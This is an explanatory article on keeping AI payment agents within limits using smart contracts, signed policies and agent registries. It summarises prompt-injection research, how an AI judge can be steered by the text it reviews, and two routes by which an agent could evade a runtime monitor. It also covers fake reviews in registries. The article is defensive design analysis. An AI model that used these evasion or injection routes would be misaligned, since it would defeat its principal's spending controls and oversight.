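# Smart contracts and signed policies as enforceable limits on AI agents

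## Placing an agent's limits outside the agent

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as making payments or calling other software, without a person approving each one. Its principal is the person or organisation that it acts for and that is responsible for it. Most such agents run on a large language model (LLM), which generates text, and ordinary software turns some of that text into actions. Developers now connect agents to payment systems. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (Gong, 2026) describes agents that buy data, computing and other services, often with stablecoins, which are digital tokens that their issuers aim to hold at the value of an ordinary currency. Gong points out that a program that only analyses can be wrong without moving any money, whereas a wrong payment changes who owns what. Gong calls the design goal "bounded autonomy", meaning the widest set of actions that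 a principal can safely delegate.

A principal can write an agent's limits into its instructions or place them in something outside the agent, such as a smart contract or a signed policy. A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that can hold money and release it when fixed conditions are met. A signed policy is a machine-readable statement, digitally signed by its issuer, of what an agent may do, within what limits and until when.

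Suppose a company lets an agent pay three approved suppliers in a dollar stablecoin, up to $2,000 a payment and $10,000 a week, for 30 days. The agent must not pay any sanctioned party, meaning anyone whom a government has barred from receiving funds. It must also seek the best value and treat the suppliers fairly. If the weeks run from the first day, the 30 days extend into a fifth week, so the weekly cap, if enforced, limits total spending to $50,000 whatever else goes wrong. Whether the caps are enforced depends largely on where the company puts them.

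### Why an instruction is not a limit

The company could put these terms in the agent's prompt, the text that the model receives with its task. This would make the agent more likely to comply, but it could still make a $3,000 payment, because the same model that reads the instruction also produces the payment order, and nothing checks the order before the money is sent.

Models misread or lose track of instructions fairly often. In *CCTU* (2026), a benchmark of tool use under several simultaneous constraints, every model broke constraints in more than half of the instances, and DeepSeek-V3.2 did so in 86.83% of them. Much of the difficulty was in keeping to limits on the number of tool calls. When GPT-5.1 reasoned at length, it kept to some caps on individual tools better but exceeded the cap on total calls more often, perhaps because longer deliberation led to more exploratory calls. A weekly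 spending cap is a similar constraint because it also limits a running total across many separate actions.

Prohibitions seem especially fragile. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026) reports, from 4,416 trials with models from seven developers, that agents become less reliable at obeying prohibitions over a long context but continue to follow instructions to do something. A prohibition such as "Pay no sanctioned party" could weaken in this way if 30 days of invoices make the context long.

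An agent can also follow its instructions and still break a rule because it lacks a fact. In *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents*, Wu and Gong (2026) describe actions that look valid and that the user wanted, but whose compliance depends on facts the agent can't see. For example, an agent might order from a supplier without knowing that it was added to a sanctions list that morning. Wu and Gong's enforcement layer, which had access to the missing facts, did much better than a filter that checked only content, though under conditions they call favourable. Enforcing a rule outside the agent therefore helps only if the enforcement layer has the relevant facts.

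These results probably overstate the problem for the strongest models. In *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (2026), agents received their constraints at every step and still broke some of them, but the experimenters had deliberately chosen models that were not capable enough to make violations rare. Checking from outside helps newer models too. *PolicyGuard* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) added a second LLM that read the same dialogue as the agent and checked the agent's conduct against company policy. On simulated airline customer-service tasks, the share that agents got right in all four trials rose by 12 percentage points for GPT 5.4, 6 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 12 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. However, the checker is itself a language model and reads much the same text as the agent, some of which outsiders may have written.

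Text from outsiders is the more serious problem. In indirect prompt injection, someone with no access to the agent places instructions in a web page, email or document, and the model follows them as though they came from its principal. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C traces this weakness to how LLMs work. Database software can mark input as data so that it never runs as a command, which prevents SQL injection, an older attack that hides commands in the input to a database query. An LLM enforces no such boundary, because it receives instructions and data as a single run of text and predicts what comes next. David C doubts that anyone will ever fix the flaw completely, calls the LLM an "inherently confusable deputy", and advises designers to concentrate on deterministic safeguards, with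 no LLM in them, that constrain what the system can do.

Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, measured how often such redirection works. In their public competition, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models across 41 scenarios. In most scenarios, an attempt counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and its final message to the user gave no sign of it. Some attempts succeeded against every model, with rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Dziemian and colleagues treat these rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks because participants saw the conversation beforehand and knew exactly which action to aim for, advantages that real attackers usually lack. The models date from 2025, but according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the organisers held further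 rounds up to August 2026, and the scenarios include unintended financial transactions.

Even a 0.5% attack success rate is too high to rely on for a spending limit. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, an attacker would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 200 attempts. Real attempts are not independent, and an alert company might notice them well before the 200th. But nothing in a prompt caps how much money a successful attack can take.

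### An enforcement point that every action must pass

The US Air Force faced a version of this problem more than fifty years ago, when it wanted people with different clearances to share one computer. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, assumed that one of those users was malicious and already had legitimate access, so a barrier around the machine would not help. The remedy was a "reference monitor", which compares every attempt to use a program, file or device with a list of what the user may do. Anderson required the mechanism that does the comparing to be tamper-proof, to run every time, and to be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Honeywell's GCOS III operating system did not meet these requirements because it suspended its memory checks while its supervisor program worked on a user's behalf, and at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions it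 was far too big to verify.

An agent that has read hostile text is much like Anderson's malicious user, because it has legitimate access and nobody can predict what it will try.

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) uses the term "complete mediation" for the requirement that a system check every access to every object for authority. The requirement covers start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal operation. To meet it, the system needs a reliable way to identify who made each request. The requirement is also a reason to be skeptical of reusing the result of an earlier check, because a program that saves the result must update it whenever the authority changes. *Principles of Computer System Design* (Saltzer and Kaashoek, 2009) lists three things to check for every requested action: authenticity (who sent it), integrity (whether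 anyone has altered it) and authorization (whether the rules allow it).

For the supplier payments, the enforcement point is whatever component can refuse a transfer. If the agent also has the login to the company's ordinary bank account, mediation is incomplete, even if the rules on the stablecoin are strict. If the agent can edit the list of approved suppliers, the mechanism is not tamper-proof. If the company checks each supplier against the sanctions list only on the first day, it relies on a saved answer for the other 29 days.

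Saltzer and Schroeder also advised designers to base access on permission rather than exclusion, so that an accidental omission blocks access instead of allowing it. If a clerk mistakenly leaves a supplier off an approved list, the payment fails and somebody complains, whereas if a name is missing from a sanctions list, the payment goes through and quite possibly nobody notices.

### Szabo's smart contracts

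Szabo's 1997 article *Smart Contracts* extended a similar idea from protecting stored information to enforcing promises. He proposed embedding contractual clauses, such as those on collateral or property rights, in hardware and software so that breaking them becomes expensive, sometimes prohibitively so. Szabo describes the vending machine as the ancestor of smart contracts. It takes coins and dispenses change and a product at the displayed price, and its lockbox is secure enough as long as breaking in costs more than the till contains.

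Szabo's longer example is a car that secures a loan. A digital lock admits only the owner, but the lender also needs a way in. The design therefore includes a back door that opens only after the borrower has missed payments for a certain time and closes permanently with the final payment. Szabo adds that the system must also allow for hardship and circumstances, since nobody should disable a car doing 75 on the freeway. The lock is cheaper than a repossession agent, but a computer protocol, unlike most paper contracts, has to be complete and unambiguous, so somebody has to anticipate cases like the freeway and write them into the protocol.

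Szabo divided protections against breach of contract into proactive ones, which make a breach impossible, and reactive ones, such as reputation, lawsuits and damages. A spending cap in code is proactive, while suing the recipient of a wrong payment is reactive and requires finding the recipient.

The 1997 proposal did not require a blockchain. Bitcoin's design appeared in 2008, and Ethereum later added general programs to the shared ledger (Algithami 2026, *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains*). "Smart contract" now usually means a program on a blockchain, but such a program is not necessarily a contract that a court would enforce.

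### Keys, signatures and blockchains

Most of these systems start with a pair of numbers called the private key and the public key. The private key is a very large secret number. The public key matches it mathematically but does not reveal it, so the owner can publish it. The owner uses the private key to compute a digital signature on a particular message. Anyone with the public key can then check that this private key signed the message and that no one has altered it since. Szabo thought "digital seal" a better name than signature. The signature doesn't show who used the key, so a thief who copies the key can sign anything. Algithami calls a blockchain key a bearer asset, meaning that it gives control to whoever has it, like cash. An agent with the private key to an ordinary blockchain account can spend the entire balance.

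A hash is a short, fixed-length fingerprint calculated from data of any length by a standard method. Changing a single character of the data produces a completely different hash, and it is practically impossible to find two documents with the same hash. The company could publish the hash of its payment policy and keep the policy private. An auditor who later received a copy of the policy could recompute the hash and compare it with the published one to check whether the copy matched the original.

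A blockchain is a ledger copied across many computers, which agree on its contents by a fixed procedure. Transactions are grouped into blocks, and each block includes the hash of the one before, so altering an old entry would break every later link. Once the network has settled a transaction, no bank or administrator can ordinarily reverse it. Someone who sends a payment by mistake therefore can't dispute it as they could a card payment, and gets the money back only if the recipient returns it.

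A smart contract sits on this ledger. When someone calls it, the network's computers run the same code on the same inputs and get the same result. Such computation is on-chain, and anything that happens on ordinary computers is off-chain. The caller pays a fee, known on Ethereum as gas, which grows with the amount of computation and storage, so every extra check adds to the fee each time it runs. If a check fails, the contract can revert, which means the network cancels the whole transaction but the caller still pays for the gas used. In the example, a request for $2,001 would revert and move no stablecoin.

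A smart contract's code can read only what is on the ledger, so it cannot check a web page to find out whether a government has sanctioned a supplier or whether a delivery arrived. An oracle supplies such outside facts to a contract, usually by posting them on-chain. The contract applies its rule to whatever the oracle posted, so a stale or false report produces a wrong decision even when the code runs correctly.

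### Three places to hold a rule

With these parts, a company can keep a rule outside its agent. The rule can be in code that controls the asset, in a signed policy that the other party checks, or in a registry or credential that people consult before they make a deal. Gong lists versions of all three (smart wallets, policy controls and agent registries) as the infrastructure that agent payments need.

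Code that controls the asset comes closest to Anderson's reference monitor. The company puts its stablecoins in a smart contract that contains the suppliers' three addresses, the two caps and the end date. The agent can request a payment but has no key that moves the money directly (how these powers are divided depends on the wallet's design). A confused or hijacked agent, or a supplier colluding with it, can request any payment, but the contract makes the transfer only if the recipient, amount and date meet its rules. The drawbacks are that each rule has to be written as code and that a bug in the code can make the limit fail.

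A signed policy relies on another party to refuse actions that exceed the agent's limits. The company signs a statement of those limits, the agent presents it with each order, and the supplier verifies the signature, the amount and the expiry date before accepting. This works without a blockchain and can cover actions other than payments, such as placing an order or agreeing to terms. However, it depends on the supplier being willing to check, and a supplier about to receive $3,000 instead of $2,000 has little reason to object. A single supplier also cannot enforce the weekly cap, because it sees only the payments it receives. A payment company that handles all three accounts could refuse oversized payments and enforce the weekly cap.

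A registry here is a shared list, usually kept by a smart contract, that links an agent's identifier to its owner and other records. A credential is an issuer's signed statement about an agent or its principal, which a third party can verify. Before taking an order, a supplier can look up the agent to see which company is responsible for it and whether that company has withdrawn it. The company can in turn ask the supplier for credentials, such as a recent statement from a screening firm that the supplier is on no sanctions list. These checks control whom a party deals with but do little to limit how much is spent afterwards. They protect only the parties that use them, and only while someone keeps the records current.

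The three differ in how close they come to complete mediation. The contract checks every transfer out of its balance because funds cannot leave any other way. The policy and the registry work only when the other party chooses to use them, or when a contract or payment processor requires the lookup before payment. The supplier example would probably need a contract that enforces the caps, the recipients and the end date itself, and consults a credential or an oracle for the sanctions rule. None of the three can enforce "best value" or "fairly" as those terms stand, because nobody has yet said what a machine should measure.

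## Deciding which rules can be enforced by machine

If the company said exactly what it meant by "best value" and "fairly", a machine might be able to enforce them. Some rules, though, cannot be enforced however precisely they are stated. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) identifies these rules for mechanisms that observe a program step by step and halt it when its next step would break the policy, as firewalls and reference monitors do. A smart contract that reverts forbidden payments is close enough for the result to apply, because Schneider found that letting a monitor reject a bad step and continue the program does not enlarge the set of policies it can enforce.

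### What a monitor can enforce by refusing

Schneider calls the sequence of steps in one run of a program an execution. The monitor must evaluate each execution by itself, because it observes no others. It has no access to future steps, so it must stop a sequence that already breaks the policy, even if later steps would have corrected the violation. It must also reject a bad execution after a finite number of steps. Schneider showed that a monitor with these constraints can enforce only safety properties, which are rules of the form "this never happens". Formally, a rule is a safety property if every forbidden execution contains a step after which no continuation could make it acceptable.

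The weekly cap in the supplier example is a safety property. To enforce it, the contract stores T, the total paid so far that week. When the agent requests a payment of *a* dollars, the contract makes the transfer only if T + *a* is at most 10,000, and then adds *a* to T. The company can combine several monitors like this, such as one for the weekly total, one for the size of each payment and one for the recipient. A payment goes through only if all of them allow it, so the company can write and test each limit separately.

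Some safety properties are still unenforceable, because the monitor must also be able to prevent the bad event. Schneider's example is a rule that nobody waits more than a set number of seconds for a resource. The breach happens at a definite moment, but no monitor can keep time from passing. The contract can enforce "no payment after day 30" by refusing a payment on day 31, but for the same reason, no refusal can enforce "pay every invoice within 30 days".

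Schneider also considers a seller who has taken a customer's money. A monitor can bar the seller from doing anything except serving that customer, but the seller can comply by doing nothing.

### Duties to act

A monitor that can hold back a program's actions and insert actions of its own can enforce some duties. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker studied such monitors, called "edit automata", in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005). An edit automaton lets the program continue as though its actions had taken effect, but withholds them until the whole sequence is valid. It can therefore enforce all-or-nothing transactions, or a rule that a program which does anything must eventually record an audit entry. If the program never records the entry, its other actions never take effect. A blockchain's revert works on a similar principle.

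A monitor can't always hold actions back. If a program sends an email and needs the reply to continue, the monitor has to let the email go and can't undo it later. Nor can a monitor insert an action that needs a secret key it doesn't have. Ligatti and colleagues also found a problem with overlapping duties. Suppose a program must eventually close every resource it opens, but always opens the next one before closing the last. The program closes each resource, but they are never all closed at once, so a monitor that waited until they were would wait forever. The same would happen to a monitor that waited for a company to have no outstanding invoices, if the company always had some.

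In the supplier example, a duty to pay is partly enforceable. The contract holds the money, so the company could program it to pay an approved invoice when anyone calls it on the due date, but someone still has to make the call. The suppliers' duty to deliver is harder to enforce because the contract doesn't hold the goods. It can withhold payment or keep a deposit, which may be enough to persuade a supplier to deliver.

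### Rules about many runs at once

Some rules cannot be checked by looking at a single run. Clarkson and Schneider introduced the term "hyperproperty" in 2008 for a rule that accepts or rejects a whole set of runs. An example is a service-level agreement that promises a certain average response time, since one slow response does not break it.

Non-discrimination rules often have this form too. To find out whether an agent rejected a supplier because of who owns it, the company would have to know whether the agent would have accepted the same quote from a supplier with a different owner. A monitor can't observe that because it never happened.

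The company can approximate a non-discrimination rule with a monitor that receives every decision by every agent and treats them as one long execution. The monitor calculates rejection rates for different groups of suppliers and suspends the agents when the gap passes a threshold. Schneider notes that enforcing a stricter policy also enforces the original one, at the cost of forbidding some acceptable conduct. But the threshold is not a stricter form of non-discrimination, because an agent could discriminate in individual cases while keeping the rates level. The rates could also differ for good reasons.

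### Four questions to ask of a rule

Schneider's theorem assumes that the monitor receives every relevant step, that what it receives is correct, and that the program cannot tamper with it. Real systems often fail to meet these assumptions. Together with the theorem, they suggest four questions to ask before trying to enforce a rule:

1. Does the action pass the enforcement point?
2. Can that point compute the rule from the data it receives?
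3. Are those data true?
4. Does the harm show in one action, or only in a sequence of actions or across several agents?

The table applies them to the supplier example, with the smart contract that holds the stablecoins as the enforcement point.

| Rule | Passes the contract? | Computable there? | Are the data true? | Where the harm shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay only three suppliers | Yes | Yes, from the recipient's address | If the company entered the right addresses | One payment |
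| $2,000 a payment | Yes | Yes | Yes, the request fixes the amount | One payment, unless the agent splits a bill |
| $10,000 a week | Yes | Yes, from a stored total | Yes | A sequence of payments |
| Stop after 30 days | Yes | Yes, from the time recorded in the block | Accurate enough for a limit in days | One payment |
| Pay no sanctioned party | Yes | Only with outside data | Depends on who supplies the data | One payment |
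| Seek best value | No, the agent chooses before it pays | Not as written | Depends on quotes and quality reports | A comparison of several offers |
| Treat suppliers fairly | Mostly no | Not as written | Depends on records of past treatment | Many decisions, perhaps by several agents |

These answers hold only for money in the contract, not for any bank account that the agent can also use.

The two caps and the end date are the rules best suited to machine enforcement. However, the agent could get around the cap on single payments by splitting a $3,000 bill into two payments of $1,500. The contract would allow both, and only the weekly cap would limit the total. If the company mainly wants to limit large purchases, it needs a rule that applies to the whole purchase, and the contract would need a way to identify which payments belong to the same purchase.

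The company could turn "best value" into something a machine can check by requiring the agent to choose the lowest of three signed quotes. It would also need to check the choice when the agent places the order, because by payment the agent has already chosen. Even then, the rule would not guarantee best value, since the lowest quote may come from the supplier with the worst goods. Lawyers face a similar choice between precise rules and broad standards.

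### Rules that depend on earlier steps

An action that is harmless on its own can be harmful after another one. An agent that reads a customer database and then emails someone outside the company may have leaked data, even though the company allows both steps. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) proposes a general form for rules that take earlier steps into account. Each policy is a function of the agent's identity, the steps it has taken so far, the action it proposes next, and a shared record of what all the organisation's agents have done. The function outputs a score between 0 and 1, meant as the probability that the proposed action would violate the policy.

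Ordinary access control is a special case that uses only the agent's identity and the type of action, so it can't distinguish a harmless email from one sent after reading the database. Kaptein and colleagues list eight sample policies and the inputs each requires. A rule on permitted operating hours depends only on the agent's registered details, so the organisation can check it before the task starts. A rule that the agent must run a privacy check before it touches personal data requires the path and the next action. A barrier between a bank's advisory agents and its trading agents requires all four inputs, because one agent's path doesn't show what another has read.

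These rules are still safety properties. Schneider's first example was a ban on sending messages after reading a file, and the monitor needs to record only whether the program has read one. Similarly, an agent may take thousands of steps, but a monitor can usually reduce them to a few values, such as the most sensitive data read so far and whether a person has approved the task.

Sharing those values among agents is harder. Suppose the company has three agents under one weekly cap and has already paid $9,000. If two agents read that total at the same moment and each pay $1,000, the company has spent $11,000. A smart contract avoids this because the network runs its calls in a single order, so the second request would revert. Kaptein and colleagues describe software from Kyvvu, a company with which two of them are affiliated. The software's shared record takes time to become consistent, and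 they acknowledge that it may miss violations when many agents act at once.

If each policy gives an action a score *p*, the combined score is 1 minus the product of all the 1 − *p* values. When every score is 0 or 1, as with the supplier caps, the formula blocks any action that breaks a rule. With graduated scores, however, twenty policies that each give a score of 0.05 produce a combined score of about 0.64, which might block an action that no single policy would have stopped. The formula also treats the policies as independent, although real ones often respond to the same fact. Nobody has yet calibrated the scores against actual violations, so in Kyvvu's software they indicate severity rather than probability.

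The paper reports no experiments. Its authors name two ways an agent could escape. An agent that can write and run its own code might reach a tool without passing the enforcement point. An agent that knew its own scores might plan a path whose steps each stay below the threshold but together achieve something forbidden. They consider the second unlikely for current agents but call that assumption fragile.

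### Costs known only after the action

A cap also fails if the monitor receives the amount too late. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) studies budgets for the resources that agents consume, such as tokens, the small units of text by which LLM providers charge. Its "contracts" are specifications that ordinary software enforces without a blockchain. The paper cites a team whose agents were stuck in a loop of clarifying questions for eleven days and ran up a $47,000 bill.

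The exact number of tokens a call uses is known only when the call finishes. A monitor can therefore refuse the next call once the agent has exhausted its budget, but it can't stop the current call from going over it. Ye and Tan classify limits on the number of calls, on repetitions and on duration as fully enforceable, and cost ceilings as only approximately enforceable.

Ye and Tan report zero violations of their conservation rule in 50 trials of a three-agent research pipeline, meaning that the budgets assigned to the agents never added up to more than the total. However, an agent could still exceed its own budget. In one trial, an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens used 56,000, or 40% more, before the software halted it.

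Budgets can nevertheless prevent much larger losses. On 70 programming problems, agents with a budget of 50,000 tokens and at most three rounds of revision used an average of 3,461 tokens. Agents with no token budget and up to six rounds used an average of 34,606. The agents with budgets solved 52.9% of the problems and the others solved 60.0%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of hard enforcement, because the agents with budgets also received messages about how much they had left.

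If no call can use more than *m* tokens, the monitor can prevent the overshoot by refusing to start a call unless at least *m* tokens remain. The agent will then sometimes stop with tokens unused. The supplier payments don't need this margin because each request states its amount in advance, but the company would need it if the agent bought a service that charges by usage.

### Agents that comply separately and discriminate together

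de la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero (2026), in *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory*, show how a fairness rule can fail although every component passes its own check. The authors work at the bank Santander's AI lab. Their example concerns loans to two groups of people who are equally creditworthy, but one group has "thin files", meaning short credit histories, so estimates of its members' creditworthiness are less certain.

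Each component in the example calculates a cautious score by subtracting a penalty for uncertainty from its estimate of the applicant's creditworthiness. It approves the loan if the score reaches a threshold. The local check tests whether two applicants with the same score in the same context receive the same decision, and they always do. But thin-file applicants receive lower scores on average because their uncertainty penalty is larger, so the components approve fewer of them.

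In a simulation with 200 components, 400 time steps and 20 repetitions, the gap between the two groups' approval rates grew from 5 to 41 percentage points without any violation of the local check. The researchers then added a monitor for the whole population. Whenever the gap exceeded 5 points, the system reduced the authority of a tenth of the components and applied a correction proportional to the excess. This held the gap at 5.2 points.

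The gap grew largely because the researchers programmed the components to become more averse to uncertainty during the run. The data were synthetic, and the components were fixed decision rules rather than LLMs. The monitor also had direct access to the true gap, whereas a real lender might not know which group each applicant belongs to, or might find out too late. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues say that the sizes of these effects will not carry over to real lending.

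The failure also probably does not depend on having many agents. A single component with the same penalty would approve fewer thin-file applicants too. The local check misses this because it tests whether decisions are consistent with the scores and does not count approvals by group. A bank that measured each component's approval rates by group would probably notice the problem without a monitor covering all the agents. Such a monitor is more clearly necessary when each agent makes too few decisions for its rates to be reliable, or when the rule concerns a total across agents.

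If a company ran twenty purchasing agents and each marked down suppliers with few past orders, a new supplier might never win an order. Every agent could show that it had scored every supplier the same way, and the smart contract would correctly approve each payment to the established firms. To detect the pattern, the company would have to record rejected offers as well as payments, and decide how large a gap between new and established suppliers it would accept.

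### Oracles and AI judges

The sanctions rule needs an oracle, and a valid signature on the oracle's report does not make the report true. This is called the oracle problem. Requiring several firms to agree helps only to the extent that they make different mistakes. If they all copy the same government list with the same delay, they will all be wrong at the same time.

For vague terms, the outside input has to include a judgment as well as a fact. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) suggests that an AI system could supply that judgment. The paper proposes controlled markets in which AI agents trade with one another under smart contracts. These contracts would contain the payment terms and the limits on a task, such as how much computing an agent may use or which data it may not touch. Ordinary contract code can't assess the quality of complex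 work, so an "AI judge" would receive the work and the contract's terms and return a verdict of pass or fail. The contract would then release or withhold the payment.

In a related proposal, an agent would place a bond in escrow before taking on a high-consequence task. If an independent AI overseer found that the agent had acted maliciously or negligently, the contract would send the bond to an insurance pool or to the injured party.

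In the supplier example, the company could ask an AI judge whether a delivered market report covered the agreed topics competently, a question that comparing numbers cannot settle. The judge could review every order, including those too small to justify a person's time. Because the contract holds the money, the supplier could not take payment before the verdict, and the company could not withhold it if the report passed.

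The contract enforces only the rule "pay if the judge says pass". If the judge wrongly accepts one bad report in twenty, the contract pays for it, and recording the verdict on a blockchain does not reduce that error rate. Mistakes may be harder to correct than in an ordinary dispute, since the network will not reverse the payment. With bonds, a false finding of negligence takes money from someone who did nothing wrong.

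The judge also has to read work written by the party that wants to be paid, and that party could include text that steers the verdict. Participants in the prompt-injection competition described earlier successfully attacked every model tested. In a footnote, Tomašev and colleagues call for robust protection against manipulation, independent bodies to provide the judges, and strict assessment of the judges' performance. They do not test a judge or say what error rate would be acceptable. Appointing several judges would help less if they ran on the same model, because an attack that worked on one would probably work on the others.

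Kaptein and colleagues avoid part of this problem by requiring policies to be deterministic, so that an auditor who uses the same inputs gets the same decision. They treat a call to an AI evaluator as another step in the agent's path, whose output the policy can use. An auditor could then confirm that the contract followed the evaluator's output, but running the evaluator again might produce a different one.

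To limit the cost of a wrong verdict, the company should let the judge release or withhold a payment, but not change the hard limits by raising a cap or adding a recipient. A judge that approved every payment could then cost the company at most $10,000 a week, all of it paid to approved suppliers. The company could also pay 90% of each invoice on delivery and leave the rest to the judge, so that a wrong verdict on a $2,000 invoice would affect only $200.

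## Identifying the agent and the party behind it

The contract in the supplier example pays only three approved addresses, but an address is a number derived from cryptographic data and doesn't show which business controls it. Similarly, when a supplier receives an order, the agent's address doesn't show which company is responsible for the debt. The company and its existing suppliers can confirm their addresses by phone. Agents that trade with strangers need another way to connect a key to an agent, and the agent to a person or organisation that a court could find.

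### Registration under ERC-8004

ERC-8004 is a proposed Ethereum standard for shared registries of agents. (ERC stands for Ethereum Request for Comments, a specification that lets separately written contracts work together.) According to *What is ERC-8004?* (Singh, 2026), a guide from the infrastructure company Alchemy, people at MetaMask, the Ethereum Foundation, Google and Coinbase proposed it in August 2025. It went live on Ethereum's main network on 29 January 2026 and now runs on more than twenty networks, although it is still a draft.

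To register its purchasing agent, the company calls a function on the Identity Registry, a smart contract. The contract creates a numbered non-fungible token (NFT) and gives it to the company. The network, the registry's address and the token's number together form an identifier that no other agent has. Whoever holds the token owns the identity and can transfer or sell it. The owner can also name a separate wallet to receive the agent's payments, but the registry accepts the change only with a signature from that wallet, and it clears the entry when the token is transferred.

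The token points to a registration file, which the owner can store on-chain or off-chain. The file gives the agent's name and description, the web addresses of its services and the kinds of trust evidence it supports. The owner can replace the file later or never supply one. OneKey's *Everything You Need to Know About ERC-8004* (2026) describes an optional check in which the owner publishes a matching file on the website the agent advertises. This check may be the most useful part of the registration for a supplier that already knows the company's website.

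Singh warns that when an identity is transferred, its reputation goes with it, so a buyer can acquire an old identity with a good record. A supplier would need to check when the identity was last transferred. One participant in *ERC-8004*, the proposal's discussion thread on the Ethereum Magicians forum, objected that the standard is a registry of service endpoints because it doesn't define what counts as an agent.

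### Feedback and validation

A second contract, the Reputation Registry, stores ratings. Any address can rate an agent, except those of its owner and authorised operators. A rating is a positive or negative number with up to two free-form tags, such as "uptime", and an optional link to an off-chain file that can include proof of payment. Reviewers can revoke a rating but not delete it. The registry has no official score. Anyone who wants a score chooses which reviewers and tags to include, and the contract returns a plain average of the matching ratings.

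An earlier draft published by Ethereum required an agent to sign an authorisation before a client could rate it, and required scores to be between 0 and 100. The deployed version dropped both requirements. An agent can no longer block ratings from clients who might complain, but people who have never dealt with it can now rate it too. According to the draft, authorisation would only partly prevent fake reviews.

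The design also includes a Validation Registry for independent checks of an agent's work. The agent's owner would ask a named validator to check a particular job, and the validator would return a score from 0 to 100. The validator might repeat the job with its own money at stake, check a cryptographic proof that a particular model produced the output, or examine evidence from a trusted execution environment (TEE), which is hardware that can prove what code it ran.

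The official main-network deployment still lacks this registry. In April 2026, Quicknode's *Contract addresses + ABIs* (2026) listed it on test networks only, and on 9 September Singh wrote that its developers had withdrawn it to rework it with TEE specialists. Some companies offer validation separately. A draft extension, *ERC-8294*, would let a network of validators replace a single validator, which an agent's owner might bribe or collude with.

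### What the registries contained in May 2026

Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, collected every identity and reputation event on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base from launch to 13 May 2026. They found 173,473 registered agents and about 155,000 feedback records.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
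| Agents with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Feedback from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no feedback left after its removal | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of one feedback record | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

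The paper counts services that a file declares, so the share that work may be even lower, although the abstract describes the services as "live". On Ethereum, 53% of agents had no link to a file. On BNB Smart Chain, 83% had a valid file, but few of those files listed a service. Across the chains, 49,187 agents shared the same stock description of a trading agent, and almost all of them were on BNB Smart Chain.

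An empty registration isn't necessarily deceptive, since an owner may want to reserve an identity before launching an agent. The address that first received the token may not belong to the agent's operator. An account associated with the platform Nookplot received 6,975 identities and transferred 6,909 of them to different addresses. Anyone trying to find the operator would have to follow the later transfers, and would still find only an address, not a name.

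The feedback was no easier to interpret. On Base, 764 ratings were above 100, and 730 of those were revenue figures. On Ethereum, ratings tagged "review" mixed a five-point scale with a hundred-point scale, so filtering by tag would not produce a meaningful average. At least 98.7% of the feedback on each chain had neither a proof of payment nor a link to a task. The researchers also found that only 6.2% of Base reviewers had made any payment of the type used by x402, a protocol for buying web services with stablecoins. That test counted payments to anyone, not just to the agent under review, but it would miss a client who paid by ordinary transfer or used a free service.

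One record can greatly raise or lower a typical agent's score, because the contract takes a plain average and sets almost no limit on the size of a rating. The most-rated agent had 1,552 records averaging 99.9, and one more could have brought that average to zero. Capping ratings at 100 would prevent this, but one extra top rating would still be enough to lift the median agent on each chain past a threshold of 90.

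Agents on Base whose payments the researchers could trace had received a median of $0.70, about 259 times the cost of one record. These sums are small, and the study does not show that anyone lost money because of a false score. The specification is designed for users to select reviewers they trust, and it does not recommend trusting an average of everyone's ratings. However, a company that has just encountered an agent may not know any of its reviewers.

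### How the study inferred coordination

A new blockchain address needs currency to pay for gas, so somebody has to fund it. Xiong and colleagues identified the first address to fund each reviewer, then that funder's first funder, and so on. They grouped reviewers whose chains of funding led back to the same address, and merged groups from different blockchains if the same address appeared in them. They excluded smart contracts as funders. The shares in the table come from these groups.

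This method could flag independent reviewers as coordinated. Two strangers who withdraw money from the same cryptocurrency exchange may have the same first funder, because exchanges often pay withdrawals from ordinary accounts. The paper describes an exclusion for smart contracts but none for exchanges. A business that gives its customers a little currency to get started would also make them look coordinated.

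The method also misses campaigns in which each address has a separate source of funds. In a separate behavioural analysis, the researchers found an operator on Base who had funded 80 reviewer addresses through a contract. Each address gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of the addresses made no transactions afterwards. The main test would probably have missed this group because it excludes contract funders.

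Some flagged groups behave in ways that are much more likely to result from coordination than from chance. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 reviewers linked by one funder wrote 21,863 records about 312 agents, and 73% of those records gave a score of 70.

Coordinated feedback doesn't always inflate scores, though. Among agents that had other feedback left, removing the flagged records lowered the median score by 11 points on Ethereum but raised it by 9.1 points on BNB Smart Chain. Some of the flagged activity may therefore come from automated rating services rather than from sellers promoting themselves. The evidence for self-promotion is strongest on Ethereum, where removing flagged records lowered the median score by 15.9 points among agents with a valid file and a service, the agents clients are most likely to hire.

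On Base, records with a claimed proof of payment were as likely to come from flagged reviewers as records with no evidence (92.6% in both cases). The registry does not verify these proofs, so a reviewer can enter anything.

### Proposed repairs to the registries

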